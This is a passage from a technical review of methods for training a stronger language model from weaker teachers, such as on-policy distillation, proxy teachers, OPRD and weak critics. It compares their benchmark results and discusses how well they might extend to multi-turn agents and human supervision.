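An earlier method also goes past the teacher, but from a different starting point. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, show that on-policy distillation is a form of reinforcement learning whose reward is the log ratio between the teacher and a reference model. Increasing the weight λ on that reward above 1, which they call reward extrapolation, leads to this optimum:

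log π_student = log π_teacher + (λ − 1) · (log π_teacher − log π_reference)

The student moves to the teacher and then past it in the same direction. In the experiments, the teachers were larger than the student or came from reinforcement learning on the student, so moving in that direction usually improved the student. With a weaker teacher, it may not. In the example, if the reference is the student's own starting point and λ is 2, the probability of checking falls from 50% to 16%, well below the teacher's 30%. Direct-OPD avoids this because it measures the teacher's change from an earlier version of itself.

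### A proxy teacher from two weak models

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, turn a similar difference into an explicit target. They take a better and a worse weak model and subtract the worse one's raw token scores, or logits (z), from the better one's. They add the result to the scores of the student's starting model:

proxy teacher = softmax( z_start + c · (z_better − z_worse) )

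The softmax function converts scores into probabilities, and c sets the strength of the change. The student then learns from this proxy by ordinary on-policy distillation. If the two weak models are the same model before and after reinforcement learning, the proxy has the same form as Direct-OPD's ideal student, with c in place of 1/α. The methods differ mainly in that Direct-OPD treats the shift as a reward and adjusts the penalty α during training, while Yu and colleagues fix the target in advance and also use other kinds of model pairs.

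They trained Qwen3-8B with three teacher pairs. The first was a 4-billion-parameter model after and before reinforcement learning. The second was a 4-billion-parameter model and a 0.6-billion-parameter model. The third was a 4-billion-parameter model given a correct hint and the same model given a wrong one. The table gives average percentage scores on four mathematics and three coding benchmarks.

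| Training of Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0 | 57.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 45.7 | 59.7 |
| On-policy distillation from the reinforcement-trained 4B model | 46.5 | 58.7 |
| Proxy from reinforcement learning | 51.8 | 60.9 |
| Proxy from model size | 23.0 | 58.8 |
| Proxy from hints | 18.4 | 58.7 |

The reinforcement-trained 4B model scored 48.8 on mathematics and 61.5 on code, so the student passed it only on mathematics. That teacher was weak in the sense that it was smaller than the student, but it was far more accurate at the start because it had already trained on the task, as the 2023 teachers had. The other two pairs contained only models that scored below the untrained student, and they helped much less. Almost half of the size pair's gain came from one competition, where the student's score rose from 9.0 to 20.1.

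Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation*, cast further doubt on the size pair. They trained Qwen3-8B as the student with each of nine pairs of models. Pairs whose difference came from reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning on the task improved the student by about 10 to 32 points. Four pairs that differed only in size gave much smaller gains or none. Training on a task changes a model in a direction related to that task, whereas models of different sizes can differ in many irrelevant ways. Even a useful difference did not improve every student they tried.

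Even when the shift comes from reinforcement learning, the student shouldn't copy all of it. *Waypoint-OPD* (2026) uses a third copy of the teacher, from the middle of its training, and weights the shift according to whether early and late training changed the teacher's preferences in the same direction. With 4-billion-parameter teachers, it had the best average among the distillation methods compared for all three larger students, in both mathematics and code. *On-Policy Delta Distillation* (2026) uses the shift only where it agrees with ordinary distillation. With a weak teacher, that restriction would discard useful parts of the shift. In the example of checking a result, the shift would train the student to check more, but ordinary distillation would train it to check less, so the student would learn nothing at that point.

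### Amplifying the student's own verified gradient

In the methods above, the weak models still determine where the student ends up. On-Policy Reverse Distillation, or OPRD, which Park and colleagues developed, gives that role to an outcome signal. The student writes eight answers to each question, a program scores them, and reinforcement learning computes an update g that makes the better-scoring answers more likely. The teacher's shift at each token supplies only a direction, a vector d of length 1. OPRD enlarges the part of the update that lies along this direction:

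g′ = g + λ · (d · g) · d

When λ is 0.5, a component of 2 along the teacher's direction becomes 3 and a component of −2 becomes −3, while the rest of the update stays the same. So the teacher's direction determines which part of the update grows, but the scores determine whether the student moves with the teacher or against it. If g is zero, g′ is zero too, so the teacher can't move the student when the scores produce no update. Park and colleagues prove this for the student's token scores, and note that the proof doesn't extend to the network's parameters.

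Early in training, moves against the teacher are often mistakes, because a correct final answer also reinforces any bad steps that led to it. OPRD therefore amplifies moves with the teacher from the start and gradually begins to amplify moves against it. When the researchers amplified only moves against the teacher, performance fell to nearly zero.

The table compares OPRD with other training methods. The teachers had 3 to 8 billion parameters and the students 7 to 14 billion. Results after training are averages over five checkpoints, so they reflect both how fast the student learned and how well it performed at the end.

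| Model or training | Mathematics | Logic puzzles | Code | Visual tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 38.7 | 44.7 | 38.2 | 67.7 |
| Student before training | 26.0 | 5.0 | 27.7 | 54.8 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 39.4 | 41.8 | 35.8 | 64.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 39.4 | 42.8 | 38.5 | 65.6 |
| Both combined | 44.0 | 44.4 | 36.3 | 64.7 |
| OPRD | 51.9 | 55.2 | 40.1 | 67.5 |

On-policy distillation scored close to the teacher in every column, as expected from its loss. Park and colleagues also compared OPRD with other methods on one mathematics test and two puzzle tasks. OPRD averaged 60.8, the proxy teacher 49.2, Yuan and colleagues' method of imitating the weak teacher's correct solutions 48.6, reinforcement learning alone 45.4, the teacher itself 44.0 and Direct-OPD 37.8. The comparison favours OPRD in two ways. OPRD learns from a score for each of the student's answers,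 which Direct-OPD and the proxy teacher don't use. Park and colleagues also ran those two methods with the settings from their original papers, although both are sensitive to how strongly they apply the shift.

OPRD fails when the student almost never succeeds, because there is no update to amplify if all eight answers to a question get the same score. In one test with a small student whose answers were mostly invalid, OPRD stayed below 20%, while on-policy distillation from a larger teacher reached 40.5%. Long tasks would create the same problem. In the earlier example with independent errors, the student completes 22% of 50-step tasks, so about 86% of groups of eight attempts would contain both successes and failures. On 200-step tasks, under 2% of groups would contain both. Partial credit would help, as it does when students learn from scored weak trajectories.

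The shift can also include side effects of the teacher's training. On a puzzle about rotating a coloured cube, reinforcement learning had made the teacher's answers much shorter. OPRD amplified the shortening, and the student plateaued at 52.5%. When the researchers measured the shift from a later copy of the teacher, whose answers were already short, the student reached 89.5%.

### Critiques instead of answers

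A teacher that can't solve a problem may still detect that a solution skips a case. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a weak model commented on a strong model's answer, and the strong model then revised it. The critique only has to suggest a useful step, such as checking a boundary case. On 60 AIME problems, a critic that solved 40% alone raised a stronger model's accuracy from 71.7% to 75.0%, a difference of two problems.

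To test how much critique quality matters, they gave the strong model, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters), up to 16 attempts at each question and counted the question as solved if any attempt was right. The best critique for a question was one that had turned a wrong answer into a right one, and the worst was one that had done the reverse. They used the known answers to find these critiques and reused the same one for all attempts at that question.

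| Critique of each attempt | Science questions (GPQA) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|
| None, no revision | 83.8 | 77.8 |
| Written for that attempt | 90.4 | 90.8 |
| Best, reused | 92.4 | 90.9 |
| Random, reused | 87.4 | 88.5 |
| Worst, reused | 83.3 | 88.0 |

The worst critiques removed the entire benefit on the science questions, but on instruction following they still left the model ten points ahead of no critique. Part of that gain probably comes from the chance to revise, which the model without a critic didn't have. A fairer baseline would let the model revise its answer without a critique.

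Jin and colleagues then trained strong models to answer as if they had already received the critique. The same model is both teacher and student, but only the teacher has the critique in its prompt. The teacher gives probabilities for each token of the student's original answer, and training moves the student's probabilities toward them. The strong model's accuracy on instruction following rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On science questions, a 4-billion-parameter student's accuracy rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six passes through the data, then fell to 39.3% after ten. The test had only 121 questions, so the peak gain was about five more correct answers.

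Before training, Jin and colleagues discarded every critique that did not lead to a correct revised answer. The weak critic wrote the comments, but they used correct answers to select which ones the student learned from. Training without this filter could do harm, given the effect of the worst critiques on science questions, but they don't report such a run.

For a coding agent, a critique such as "you haven't confirmed that the program uses this file" is easier to give than the right edit. A supervisor's ignorance also does less harm in a critique than in a DAgger label, because the agent can check the file and find that the concern was mistaken. But an agent that follows a bad suggestion may spend many turns on it, a problem that the experiments with critics did not have.

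### Feedback late in an attempt

All the token-by-token methods assume that the weak models' probabilities are informative throughout the student's answer. In *Prefix Teach, Suffix Fade*, Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) found reason to doubt this even for a strong teacher. They used a 30-billion-parameter teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student on written mathematics. At each point in the student's answer, they took the student's four most likely next tokens and measured the gap between the teacher's two highest scores among them.

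This preference weakened as answers went on. Near the end, the teacher still disagreed with the student, but by a similar amount from token to token, so its feedback no longer showed which choices were worse. The researchers therefore stopped using the teacher's feedback in each answer once a statistical test detected that it had become less clear. In half of the answers where the test detected this change, it came within the first 13% of the text.

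Feedback on whole answers raised the student's average on five benchmarks from 24.9% to 36.8%, and stopping the feedback early raised it to 40.1%. A fixed limit of 4,096 tokens reached 39.4%, so most of the additional gain came from using less of the late feedback. Stopping early also raised the scores of students with 4 and 8 billion parameters about two points above full feedback. Contrast may be weak because the last lines of a solution offer few real choices, and not because the teacher is unreliable.

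A weak teacher might lose its usefulness sooner, but Liu and colleagues did not test one. The closest evidence comes from Direct-OPD. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 48.8% on the two competitions when Feng and colleagues trained it on the first 2,000 tokens of each answer, compared with 45.6% when they trained it on the first 6,000. They suggest that late in an answer, the text is unlike anything the small models would write, so the difference between those models' probabilities is large but unreliable. Training on only the first 2,000 tokens still changed the student's choices throughout answers of about 16,000 tokens.

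Agents may benefit less from such carry-over. If feedback stops early in a bug-fixing attempt, the student would learn to search the project but not to deal with the damage from its own bad edit at turn 40. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*, have the teacher take some of the turns itself, which is another way to keep attempts close to states familiar to the teacher early in training. The teacher's share of turns then falls to zero. But their teacher is also larger than the student. A weaker teacher could keep the student in familiar states only by steering it away from better solutions.

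### How far the results reach agents

Most of these experiments used written answers, where only the text changes between steps. The table lists the tasks and where correct outcomes entered the experiments.

| Method | Tasks | Where correct outcomes entered | Teacher compared with the untrained student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-OPD | Written mathematics | Teacher's earlier training | Less accurate than two of three students |
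| Proxy from reinforcement learning | Written mathematics and code | Teacher's earlier training | Smaller, more accurate |
| Proxy from model size | Written mathematics and code | None in building the proxy | Less accurate |
| Proxy from hints | Written mathematics and code | Correct hints | Less accurate |
| OPRD | Written mathematics, puzzles and code; visual tool use | Teacher's earlier training and a score for every student answer | Smaller, more accurate |
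| Weak critics | Science questions, instruction following | Choice of critiques for training | Smaller |
| On-policy distillation by Zhong and colleagues | Chores, shopping, science experiments | None, except in their remedy | Larger, more accurate |

OPRD's visual tool-use test is the only one in the table that combines a smaller teacher with repeated interaction. The student answers questions about mazes, rooms and other scenes, and can make up to 12 calls to tools that map objects or trace paths. The student's final average was 70.0, above the teacher's 67.7, and it beat the teacher on all four kinds of question. This shows that a small model's shift can help over several dependent turns. But 12 calls are few compared with the 80 turns of a bug-fixing attempt, and a wrong call uses up some of the student's limited attempts but doesn't break anything it has to repair. Park and colleagues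 didn't vary the number of turns.

In the chores, where a student's actions change its environment, token-by-token supervision from a teacher the student had already surpassed made the student worse, and the fix required knowing which attempts had succeeded. Nobody has run Direct-OPD or a proxy teacher in such an environment. Direct-OPD rewards each token for its own shift and ignores what follows, so it would discourage an edit that causes problems forty turns later only if the teacher had already learned to avoid such edits. A small model that rarely finishes long tasks would have had little chance to learn that.

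Direct-OPD doesn't check the student's answers, but it still depends on correct outcomes, because the shift it transfers to the student came from reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. If the teacher's reward had come from fallible judgements instead, the shift would carry their errors as well. The size pair is the only weak source in the table whose signal was built without correct outcomes, and it is also the one whose gains Wu and colleagues found weak or absent.

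These methods also fit human supervision poorly, because a person can't give a probability for every token an agent might write and has no earlier copy of themselves to subtract. Weak critics are the closest match to the original problem in weak-to-strong research, since a person can write a critique or say whether an attempt looks successful.
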